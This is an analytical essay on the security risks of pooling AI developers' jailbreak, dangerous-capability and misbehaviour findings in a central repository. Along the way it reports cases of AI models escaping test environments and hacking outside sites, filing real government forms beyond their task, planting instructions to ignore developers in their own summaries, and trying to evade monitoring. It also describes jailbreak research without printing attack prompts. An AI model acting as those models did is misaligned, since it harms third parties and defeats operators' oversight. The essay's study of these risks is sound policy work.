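# The security risks of a central repository of dangerous AI findings

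## What would the repository hold, and does one exist yet?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies that build the most capable AI models test them constantly. Testers find ways to talk a model past its safeguards, or find that a model scores alarmingly well on a test of weapons knowledge or does something nobody asked it to do. Each company keeps its own records of these findings, and most of those records stay inside the company.

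In a central repository, one body would hold several rival developers' records of dangerous AI findings, so that each could fix problems the others had found. This would also give spies, thieves and leakers a single place to look. How bad that tradeoff is depends first on what the repository would hold and how much of it companies and governments have already built.

### Three kinds of finding

A *finding* is a jailbreak, dangerous-capability result or misbehaviour report that a developer or outside tester has recorded about a model.

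A *jailbreak* is an input or technique that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, if a school's homework assistant refuses to write finished essays, a pupil might get one by rewording the request. That jailbreak harms nobody, but the term also covers techniques that get a model to help with a chemical weapon.

A *dangerous-capability result* is a test result showing how far a model could help with serious harm, such as weapons work or a cyberattack. A harmless example would be a record that a model solved thirty of forty puzzles from a beginners' hacking contest. The developer learns from it that the model has some basic hacking skill but poses no particular threat.

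A *misbehaviour report* records a model acting against instructions or outside its authorised scope, including near misses. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one such case. Anthropic had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications over May and August 2026. None went through, and Anthropic told the government about them itself.

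A jailbreak differs from misbehaviour in that somebody was trying to make the model go wrong. Three US agencies drew that line in October 2026, in voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision). The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) sets out their definitions. A "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so a model that obeys a hidden malicious prompt falls outside the definition. A near miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. As recently as July 2025, there was no consensus definition of an AI "incident", according to *Designing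 Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

This distinction is clear in principle but harder to apply to real findings. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), an Axios article, describes six cases of misbehaviour that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In one, an unreleased model had slipped jailbreak-like instructions into the summaries it wrote for its own later use, including directions to ignore its developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. This is a misbehaviour report, but its *payload* (the part of a finding that lets someone else reproduce it, such as exact prompts, logs or test methods) looks a lot like a jailbreak's, so a steward could not sort findings into dangerous and safe by their labels alone.

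### What a steward does

The *steward* is the body that would run the repository, and a *member* is a developer that gives it findings and may receive other members' findings in return. The steward's work has four steps. First, it receives findings, which requires a channel that members trust and a standard form that makes different companies' reports comparable. Second, it stores them. Third, it analyses them together, which only someone holding several companies' reports can do. This may show that a trick one company thought was a quirk of its own model works on four models. Fourth, it passes on what other members need, which might be the full finding, a warning without the payload, or general advice on a safeguard that keeps failing.

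A repository could help developers fix weaknesses that were first found at another company but may also exist in their own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's retrospective review found a June intrusion into an Australian government health statistics portal. Public news prompted these discoveries without a repository, so the episode supports telling other developers about failures more strongly than it supports doing so through a central store.

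### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, has the closest thing to a working repository. It launched in July 2023 with a mandate to set up secure ways of sharing safety information. At first, it helped notify researchers at other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025) describes a voluntary agreement to share information directly, which all the Forum's members signed in March 2025. The Forum later named the six companies taking part: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

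The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning (corrupting the data from which a model learns).
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, with information on who might be behind them.
- Capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, to carry out cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

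These categories only partly match the three kinds of finding. Jailbreaks and dangerous-capability results clearly fit. Threat information is mostly about attackers, so the repository would hold it in addition to findings about models. Misbehaviour reports have no category of their own. The closest is "model autonomy", but a record that a model *can* act on its own for hours is different from a record that it filed 20 visa applications. The Forum does see a place for some of this material. Its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, argues that near misses and other minor warning signs generally suit voluntary channels better than compulsory ones.

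The Forum covers only a few severe risks because it hopes to bring together the teams who build the fixes and to spare them large numbers of reports they cannot use. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported on its first year. Members, which are rival companies, had shared information in all three categories, including what the Forum called "jailbreak repositories". The Forum also planned to develop tools and other artifacts that would help the wider field but were "too sensitive to release publicly given their associated information hazards". An *information hazard* is a risk of harm from the spread of true information.

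Outsiders can't tell how much material there is, because the update doesn't give the number of findings. Its one sentence on security mentions "legal and technical infrastructure" for confidential exchange, but doesn't specify where the material is stored, who can open it or what happens after a breach. The word "repositories" also leaves it unclear whether a central store exists. Members may have put their collections on a server that the Forum runs, or they may have sent copies to each other, in which case there are up to six stores and no central one. In May the Forum described using its infrastructure to "develop, host and distribute" a broader range of safety tools as something it had yet to do.

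The Forum also offers little evidence that the sharing works. It credits the sharing with concrete improvements at member firms and with guidance and test datasets on prompts that could serve both legitimate and harmful ends in biology and cybersecurity. It gives no example of a jailbreak that one member blocked because another had reported it. Confidentiality may well explain the omission, but the claims of success rest on the Forum's own word.

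The Frontier Model Forum plans to extend information sharing beyond its members, starting with a pilot for other frontier developers. As of June 2026, the latest news entry on *FMF Information Sharing*, its standing page on the agreement, was the May brief, and the three categories had not changed.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

A second scheme grew out of the Hugging Face attack. Days later, the chip maker Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that develops and shares security tools for AI. On 4 August 2026 the Linux Foundation, the open-source software non-profit that now runs the alliance, presented a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it.

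SAFE would be a steward in nearly the full sense. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), it would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, make sure affected organisations are told in time, look for controls that repeatedly fail, and turn the results into guidance that organisations can check for themselves. Reviews would cover the whole system around a model, including its tools, monitoring and operators. The proposal favours learning over blame, and governance that no single vendor controls. Where appropriate, SAFE would publish reusable tests and detection rules. The proposal follows the example of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary and confidential scheme for learning from flight safety problems.

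The draft also has deadlines, which reporters set out when it appeared:

| Step | Deadline in the draft |
|---|---|
| Tell customers of a credible data exposure | 72 hours |
| Send a confidential first report to SAFE | 4 business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Report on the fix | 90 days |

Cybersecurity Dive reported the 72-hour rule, and Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reported the 90-day one. Both outlets reported the other two. Members would have to report an AI system that gets into someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would have to do so even if the agent, or the people running it, believed the target was a simulation.

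Members would also have to preserve the evidence: prompts, step-by-step records of what the agent did, permissions, and even credentials. Most of this is payload, the most sensitive part of each report, so the security risk depends heavily on whether it stays with the member or goes to the exchange. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, compared the software around an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder, and told Axios that cybersecurity experts with access to the recorders could make better judgements about controls. They probably could, but that access would also mean more people handling the payload.

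SAFE's larger problem is that it lacks several major AI developers. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI did not belong to the alliance in October 2026, though Microsoft did, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). At least four of the Forum's six members were therefore outside a scheme that mainly covers the kind of incident OpenAI and Anthropic models had just caused. The draft also offers no formal safe harbour, meaning legal protection for a company that reports its own incidents. Nvidia's representatives say they have met very little pushback, but they have not signed up the companies with the most to report.

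SAFE still appears to be a draft. In a September copy of its site, *AI security has to be built in the open*, the Open Secure AI Alliance listed it as a current request for comments. In October, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy defended the alliance by pointing to the hundreds of companies waiting for vetting, which shows interest in joining but not whether any reports have been received.

### Reports that go to governments

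The law already requires companies to send some misbehaviour reports to an authority, but nothing guarantees that other developers will receive them.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, but according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack at all, because the Act defines a serious incident by outcomes such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches to the list, but it is not binding.

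California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York and Illinois will set a 72-hour limit from the beginning of 2027, using essentially the same definition of an incident. Fischer and Presta judge that no AI breakout so far has clearly met that definition. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that California officials said the same about the Hugging Face attack. It also notes that the EU does not require developers to routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry. The brief recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and a way to share the lessons with other developers.

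California may tighten its rule. In November a panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended cutting the 15-day limit to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). In early December this was still only a recommendation, because legislators can't propose bills until 7 December.

No federal law clearly obliges a US company to report a breakout. In October, leaders of the White House's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window that would close in mid-February 2027, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in charge of designing a way for developers to flag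 breaches, hacks and other incidents. On 12 November he told the task force about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA, the Singapore news outlet. On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord. The published milestones covered auditors, board committees and internal controls, but the list in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) did not include incident reporting.

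The three agencies behind the October guidance already offer voluntary channels for reporting incidents and near misses, but it is unclear how candid companies will be in them. Hoefer observes that a report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time is also useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor. The Forum also worries that companies will hold back if joining a sharing scheme obliges them to report to a regulator. The 2015 law that protects US businesses when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December 2026.

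### How many findings

OpenAI disclosed six cases in mid-September 2026. Ten days later, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had acted in ways outside evaluators would consider problematic, including escaping test environments, hijacking websites and trying to evade monitoring.

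The figure comes from unnamed sources and has no precise definition. It mixes successful attempts with failed ones, and real-world events with tests in which the company was trying to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the episodes are not known to have caused any harm. But the order of magnitude is believable, because developers run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, and a 3% rate over 500,000 runs would give 15,000 cases. Mills's sources also expected the total to grow.

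Nobody has a comparable number for jailbreaks or dangerous-capability results. If the reported figure is even roughly right, a full repository would consist mainly of misbehaviour reports, most of them minor, and far too many for a small staff to read. OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face attack covered 50 petabytes of data, and the company used AI to pick out material for people to examine. A steward would probably have to do something similar with an archive that is mostly dull but contains some very dangerous items.

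### What exists in December 2026

Six companies exchange jailbreaks and capability results, but outsiders cannot inspect the exchange. Some incidents must also be reported to authorities, but only those above a threshold that even the Hugging Face attack may not have reached, and the authorities have no general duty to warn other developers. For most misbehaviour reports, there are only voluntary federal channels and whatever each company chooses to publish.

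SAFE's analysis of incidents across companies, the Forum's extension to other developers, California's 48-hour rule and the national reporting standard are all still proposals. No organization is publicly known to hold all three kinds of finding from all the leading developers. The US government may be the most likely to come close, since the task force is already looking at breaches, hacks and jailbreaks together.

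## Why are pooled findings worth more to a thief than the same findings kept apart?

If several developers each keep their own findings, a thief who wants all the findings has to get into every company. Once a steward holds copies, one theft is enough. The thief also learns things that no single company's file contains, such as which weaknesses the companies have in common.

### What a thief gains from the pool

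The most obvious gain for a thief is saved effort. Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the US government set up in July 2026, faces the same problem. Led by the Treasury Department, it takes in reports of flaws and helps to get them fixed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that a central store of unpatched flaws is "a juicy target for adversaries", since one break-in could replace attacks on more than a thousand software projects and companies. A steward's copy of AI findings would also give a thief one more place to try, because developers would still need their own records to repair their models.

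A thief can also compare findings from different developers, as the steward does, and see which tricks work on several companies' models. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes this as a benefit of sharing, because seemingly unrelated observations become more valuable when organisations correlate them. A thief who stole the steward's collection would get the same benefit, perhaps with the analysis already done.

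The gain from pooling is smaller for jailbreaks of public models, because a thief with one stolen jailbreak could try it on other companies' products. That might alert those companies, though, and the thief couldn't do it with models they haven't released.

The pool also shows which findings are *live*, meaning they still work because the weakness behind them has not been fixed. To follow up on its warnings, a steward has to keep a record of which members have fixed each weakness, and a thief would learn from that record which stolen findings still work and on whose models. The security firm Mandiant said in March 2026 that patches for ordinary software lagged behind working attacks by an average of seven days.

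Finally, the findings show what each developer can detect. Johnson and colleagues warn that shared security logs can expose an organisation's "protective or detective capabilities", and that attackers may respond by changing their timing, target or method. A misbehaviour report often explains which monitor detected the behaviour and how long that took. A thief can also learn from gaps in the pooled reports. If four companies have recorded a certain kind of attack and the fifth has not, the fifth may be safe from it or unable to detect it.

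A spy could also search the pool for their own methods to find out whether anyone has noticed them. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) describes a precedent in which Chinese agents who hacked Google looked through its database of surveillance targets, presumably for counterintelligence.

### When unclassified pieces make a secret

Under US classification rules, a collection can be more sensitive than its parts. Executive Order 13526 (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that the separate items do not. The compilation must also meet the usual tests for classification, including that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced. Officials therefore couldn't use it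 to classify a repository run by a purely private steward, but they might be able to if a federal agency became the steward.

Specialists have disagreed about whether classifying compilations makes sense. Quist, a classification officer at the US nuclear site Oak Ridge, argued in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991) that it usually doesn't. He reasoned that if releasing one unclassified item does no damage, releasing a thousand does none either, and that an adversary who can obtain every item can combine them without help. If a collection does reveal a secret, he argued, at least one of its items should already have been classified. One of his examples of a harmless collection was a township map based on public land records, which is useful but contains nothing new.

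Quist treated a collection differently if the compiler had added something of substance, such as an expert judgement about which items were reliable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance gave two examples of an added factor that could justify classification, namely that the information is complete for its purpose and that it represents an official evaluation. Courts have accepted similar arguments. In 1982, a federal appeals court let the US Army withhold readiness ratings for all 168 of its major combat units, although an Army regulation described the ratings of a single unit as unclassified. The judges accepted that the full set was more sensitive than the individual ratings. Quist thought they had relied mostly on generals' statements that the Army had always treated the ratings as secret.

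Quist's objection is a weak argument against protecting a repository of AI findings. Many of the findings are harmful on their own, so the total isn't zero, and a thief can't collect the unpublished ones from public sources. The objection does apply to jailbreaks that already circulate online, since a list of those is a lot like the township map. But a steward would also judge which findings are reliable and record who has fixed what, and Quist treated that kind of addition as new information. The steward's analysis may therefore need more protection than most of the reports it draws on.

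Lawyers call the broader idea the *mosaic theory*. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a federal appeals court wrote that intelligence gathering had become "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger work, because analysts can fit together thousands of harmless-looking pieces. According to Just Security, a national security law site, the government has invoked the theory increasingly often since 11 September 2001 to resist requests under the Freedom of Information Act. WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts* reported that David Pozen, then a law student, argued in the *Yale Law Journal* that the theory is by its nature especially prone to abuse. An official can claim that almost any document might reveal something when combined with others, and a judge has little means of checking.

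*The Mosaic Theory* (Jaffer, 2010) distinguishes the theory as a statement of fact from its use as an argument. The factual claim, that minor pieces of information can become significant in combination, is uncontroversial and is enough to explain a thief's interest in pooled findings. Usually, however, people put the theory forward as an argument, for instance in disputes about withholding information. The critics' concern with this use would become relevant if a steward relied on the theory to justify publishing nothing, not even a count of its findings.

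### The argument about stored keys

*Keys Under Doormats* is mainly about another kind of central store, the one created by key escrow, in which a trusted third party keeps copies of the keys that unlock people's data. In 2015, political and police leaders in the US and Britain wanted guaranteed access to encrypted messages and devices, and key escrow is one way to provide it. The US government promoted key escrow in the 1990s with an encryption device called the Clipper Chip, but eventually abandoned it.

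Abelson and colleagues argued that guaranteed police access would create "concentrated targets that could attract bad actors", because anyone who stole the keys could read whatever the police could read. Engineers normally protect extremely valuable keys by storing them offline or splitting them among several holders, but both precautions are impractical when police want data quickly. A dishonest employee of the keyholder could also abuse the keys or leak them.

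Much of this applies to a steward. Members would want urgent warnings quickly, so someone would have to be able to open the store at short notice. Members would also depend on the security of a body they don't run. Abelson and colleagues give the example of the US Office of Personnel Management. Many federal agencies lost sensitive data because its systems were insecure.

The comparison with key escrow overstates the risk, because a stolen jailbreak stops working once developers have fixed the weakness, while a stolen master key opens everything locked with it until someone replaces it. The comparison also omits a benefit, since shared findings could make members' models safer, whereas key escrow does nothing to make users' data more secure. A steward therefore has to weigh the extra risk of theft against the value of faster fixes.

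### A worked example with invented numbers

This example shows which parts of a sharing scheme add the most risk, but its numbers are invented, so we can't use them to estimate how dangerous a real repository would be.

Suppose five developers each hold a file of findings. Thieves have a 5% chance of stealing each file in any year, and each stolen file does 1 unit of harm. The expected loss across all five files is 5 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.25 units a year.

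Now add a steward with copies of all five files. It guards them better than the developers do, so the yearly chance of theft is 2%. That theft would do 5 units of harm, which adds 0.02 × 5 = 0.10 and brings the total to 0.35. (This counts a file twice if thieves take it from both the developer and the steward in one year. Counting it once gives 0.345.)

Suppose the steward also sends the full set to every member. There are then six copies of everything, five of them with the weaker protection. The chance that at least one copy leaks is 1 − 0.95⁵ × 0.98, or about 24%. Any leak exposes all five files, so the expected loss is about 1.21 files.

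The steward's copy adds 0.10 to the expected loss, and giving each member the full set adds another 0.86. Removing the steward would barely help if members still sent each other everything, because the five remaining copies would have a 23% chance of at least one leak, for an expected loss of 1.13. Members of the Frontier Model Forum may already be exchanging copies directly in this way.

Anderson (1996), in *Threats to clinical confidentiality*, explains the underlying problem in a security policy for British medical records. The likelihood of improper disclosure depends on the information's value and the number of people with access to it, and pooling records increases both. Letting a family doctor's receptionist open 2,000 patients' records is not much of a concern, but letting 32,000 receptionists each open the records of 56 million patients is a very serious one. In the same way, if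 20 people at each of five developers can open their own developer's file, full distribution would let all 100 open all five files.

Sharing should also get findings fixed sooner, which leaves fewer live findings to steal. If a fixed finding is worth nothing to a thief, the expected loss from theft is proportional to the share of findings that are still live. If only the steward holds the full set, the live share must fall by about 29% to bring the expected loss from 0.35 down to 0.25, the level with no sharing. Under full distribution, the live share must fall by about 79% to reach that level.

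So far, the full set has been worth exactly as much as its five files. If comparisons, repair records and evidence about detection make it worth 10 units instead of 5, both schemes look worse:

| Who holds the full set | Expected loss if it is worth 5 | Fall in live share needed to break even | Expected loss if it is worth 10 | Fall in live share needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.25 | none | 0.25 | none |
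| Steward only | 0.35 | 29% | 0.45 | 44% |
| Steward and all members | 1.21 | 79% | 2.42 | 90% |

A fall of 29% seems plausible only if a steward can help members without sending them the payloads. Developers found similar incidents in their own records after public news of the Hugging Face attack. Withholding payloads may be harder for jailbreaks, because engineers may need the exact input to check that a fix works.

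### Which assumptions matter

The steward's 2% chance of theft may be too low, because a richer target attracts more effort. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, studied reported attacks on US public companies from 2005 to 2014. Successful attacks were more likely at larger, more visible and more highly valued firms. They were also more likely where boards paid less attention to risk management, so good security could offset some of the added attraction. This is only indirect evidence about a steward, because the study measured the value of whole companies rather than particular stores of data, and attacks on well-known firms may have been more likely to be reported.

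If a full set is worth 5 and the steward is as likely to be robbed as a developer, at 5% a year, the expected loss would rise to 0.50, and the live share would have to fall by half to offset the increase. If the steward's chance of theft were 10%, the expected loss would be 0.75 and the live share would have to fall by 67%. The chance would have to reach about 19% before keeping everything with the steward led to the same expected loss as full distribution, 1.21. Members who received the full set would also become more attractive targets. If their own chance of theft doubled to 10%, the expected loss from full distribution would be about 2.11.

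The example also treats thefts as independent, which they aren't. Developers may use the same cloud provider or contractor, and one intelligence agency may go after all of them. If a thief who got into any one developer also got into all the others and the steward, the figure for full distribution would be 0.25, the same as for no sharing, because extra copies don't matter to someone who already has everything. Real cases lie between that extreme and full independence, so 1.21 is probably too high if the individual chances are right. But sharing can also raise those chances. A password stolen from one member might open the steward's system, and through it the other members' findings.

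The calculation also assumes that a fixed finding becomes worthless, but evidence about a developer's blind spots may stay useful after engineers have fixed the individual weaknesses. If the full set is worth 10 and the extra 5 units consist entirely of this longer-lasting knowledge, the steward-only scheme needs a 57% fall in the live share to break even. Full distribution can't break even at all, because the loss from the longer-lasting knowledge alone is 1.21 a year.

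The largest omission is harm from attackers who find weaknesses for themselves. Faster fixes protect against them too, which strengthens the case for sharing. Suppose these independent discoveries cause 1 unit of harm a year and the full set is worth 5. The steward-only scheme then breaks even if the live share falls by about 7%, and full distribution if it falls by about 43%. The case for sharing therefore depends heavily on how much harm comes from theft and how much from independent discovery.

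How much pooled findings are worth to a thief also depends on whether sharing speeds up fixes. The Internet Governance Project, which opposes a central government clearinghouse, describes a discouraging precedent in *Defending Cyberspace* (2026). The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme distributes technical signs of cyberattacks. Participation fell by 65% from its 2020 peak, to 18 federal and 87 non-federal participants in 2024, and a single private platform supplied 89% of the public collection. Many recipients ignored the indicators because they came without the context needed to act on them safely. But a handful of AI developers with dedicated safety teams might make better use of what they receive.

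Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the Carnegie Mellon team handling reports for Gold Eagle doesn't have funding for enough analysts, and that without more money, reports could wait weeks or months for review. A steward with the same backlog would accumulate live findings, making its store more valuable to a thief while its members waited for help.

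## Which findings would do harm if they leaked, and for how long?

The worked example gave every developer's file the same value, but real findings vary enormously in value. A record that a model solved a few beginners' hacking puzzles would not help an attacker, while checked instructions for a dangerous laboratory procedure might still be useful to an attacker in twenty years.

### How true information does harm

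The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which lists about thirty types of information hazard. Five of them matter here.

Three kinds of hazard concern the information itself. A *data hazard* comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea whose details a skilled person can work out alone, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing an adversary to an especially dangerous possibility among many that are already public. The payload of a finding is mostly a data hazard, but a one-line description can be an idea hazard, and a steward's list of its most urgent problems would be an attention hazard. Bostrom notes that the better defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary.

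The remaining types are *enemy hazards*, the risk that information strengthens someone who means harm, and *competitiveness hazards*, the risk that it strengthens a rival. A stolen jailbreak in a criminal's hands is an enemy hazard. One developer learning another's test methods is a competitiveness hazard, which worries companies but does not by itself endanger the public.

Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious these harms are. For a leaked finding, that depends on how much the leak adds to what attackers could find without it and how long the finding remains usable.

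### Measuring what a leak adds

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that get AI models to help with cyberattacks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easily attackers can get it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest overall rating, whatever its other scores.

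Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a critical software flaw from December 2021, to illustrate how a jailbreak can become less serious over time. A jailbreak that let an attacker use a model to find the flaw would have been serious that month, assuming no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak would rate zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

The scale also rates how easily attackers can get a jailbreak. One that a trusted tester keeps confidential scores zero on this measure, and a public one gets full marks. A leak therefore raises the score of a confidential jailbreak but not of one that was already public. Anthropic lets assessors raise the rating of a jailbreak that becomes worse in combination with other unfixed findings. A thief who stole a whole pool of findings would get those combinations too.

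The extra time a leak gives attackers depends on how quickly developers would fix the weakness and how quickly attackers would find it themselves. Suppose developers would take an average of F months and attackers an average of D months, and that neither event becomes more or less likely as time passes. A leak at the start then gives attackers an average of FD/(F + D) extra months of use. If F is one month and D is six, that is about 26 days. If F is still one month but D is one day, they gain about one day. If D is six months and nobody can fix the weakness, they gain an average of six months.

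The result is always smaller than both F and D, so a leak does lasting harm only if a finding is both hard to fix and hard to find. The formula measures only time, so it leaves out how much damage attackers do each day.

### Why jailbreaks are hard to fix

A software flaw is usually in particular lines of code, which a programmer can change and test before sending out a corrected version. No single line controls a model's refusals, because they come from training. Training the model to refuse one version of a request may leave many other versions that still work. Developers therefore also use classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block suspicious ones.

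A case from June 2026 shows what a fix can look like. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Anthropic's Fable 5 model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationality. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

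That side effect is hard to avoid, because the researchers had asked for what defenders ask for every day. A commentator quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog argued that nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs (Willison, 2026). Anthropic had already said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably not possible for any developer at present.

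Specialists disagree about how long fixes have to take. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report Google's view that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. They dispute this, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. The Fable 5 case supports them to some extent, since Anthropic had a fix in under three weeks. But the company was under unusual pressure, and the fix blocked only one technique for eliciting fairly ordinary help.

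Once a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) are available to download, nobody can patch the copies on other people's computers, so a jailbreak keeps working for as long as anyone uses the model. Such a jailbreak is still of little use to a thief, because users can easily remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any separate classifier. A jailbreak that testers found on a downloadable model is more worrying if it also works on a well-defended one.

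### How hard jailbreaks are to find

The best public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has studied more than 30 leading AI systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. AISI's testers found a *universal jailbreak* for every system they attacked. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests to one model, but it may not work on other companies' models.

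An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a public technique for breaking one model's safeguards against biological misuse. The same task took more than seven hours and required a new technique for a model released six months later. Developers defend against biological misuse more heavily than most other kinds. Davies described similar gaps in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work. Breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across companies, the time ranged from around 30 minutes to around five hours.

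Those times are for specialists, and UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer. If the seven-hour jailbreak leaked, an expert attacker would save about a working day, and a beginner might gain a jailbreak they couldn't have developed alone. UK AISI also cautions that a model's willingness to answer doesn't show that its answers are accurate or that a novice could use them.

Some later models have been much harder to break. Government, private and internal testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 before its release, and by the end of June 2026 they had not found a universal jailbreak. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a universal jailbreak has nonetheless gotten GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, to help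 with cyberattacks. They also cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques.

A leaked jailbreak does more harm when the model is hard to break. One more jailbreak would hardly matter for a model that already has hundreds, but a universal jailbreak for a model that has resisted thousands of hours of attack could be among the most valuable findings in the repository. Better safeguards therefore leave fewer jailbreaks to steal but make each one more valuable to a thief.

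### How far jailbreaks spread and how long they last

A weakness can affect several companies' models even if the same input doesn't work on all of them. *Mind the Gap*, by Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, argues that attacks on AI are "generally model independent", because a type of attack such as feeding a model misleading input could affect any model that accepts input. Ordinary software flaws, by contrast, usually belong to a particular product. The paper's argument is about types of attack, so it doesn't show how often a prompt that works on one company's model also works on another's. The gap between 30 minutes and five hours suggests that companies' defences differ enough for many prompts that work on one company's model to fail on another's.

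A jailbreak that works on several companies' models can remain dangerous after one company fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programmes for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons require confidentiality agreements. It is unclear whether those agreements let a researcher warn a second company about the same jailbreak, so the first company may fix the weakness while others never hear of it. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 explicitly allows such warnings.

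There is little good data on how long jailbreaks last. UK AISI's ten-minute attack shows that a leading model can be vulnerable to a technique that is already public. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the company now called SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence that its model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had fixed the weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would publish how long each company takes to fix jailbreaks.

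### Would attackers find the same thing anyway?

The harm from leaking a software flaw depends partly on how often people find the same flaw independently. If they often do, keeping it secret protects little and a leak adds little harm. Such rediscovery rates would be a poor guide for jailbreaks, because an attacker can use any jailbreak that unlocks the same help. If a model has a hundred of them, an attacker is much more likely to find at least one than to find the particular one in the repository. Fixes are also less effective, because blocking one jailbreak leaves the rest.

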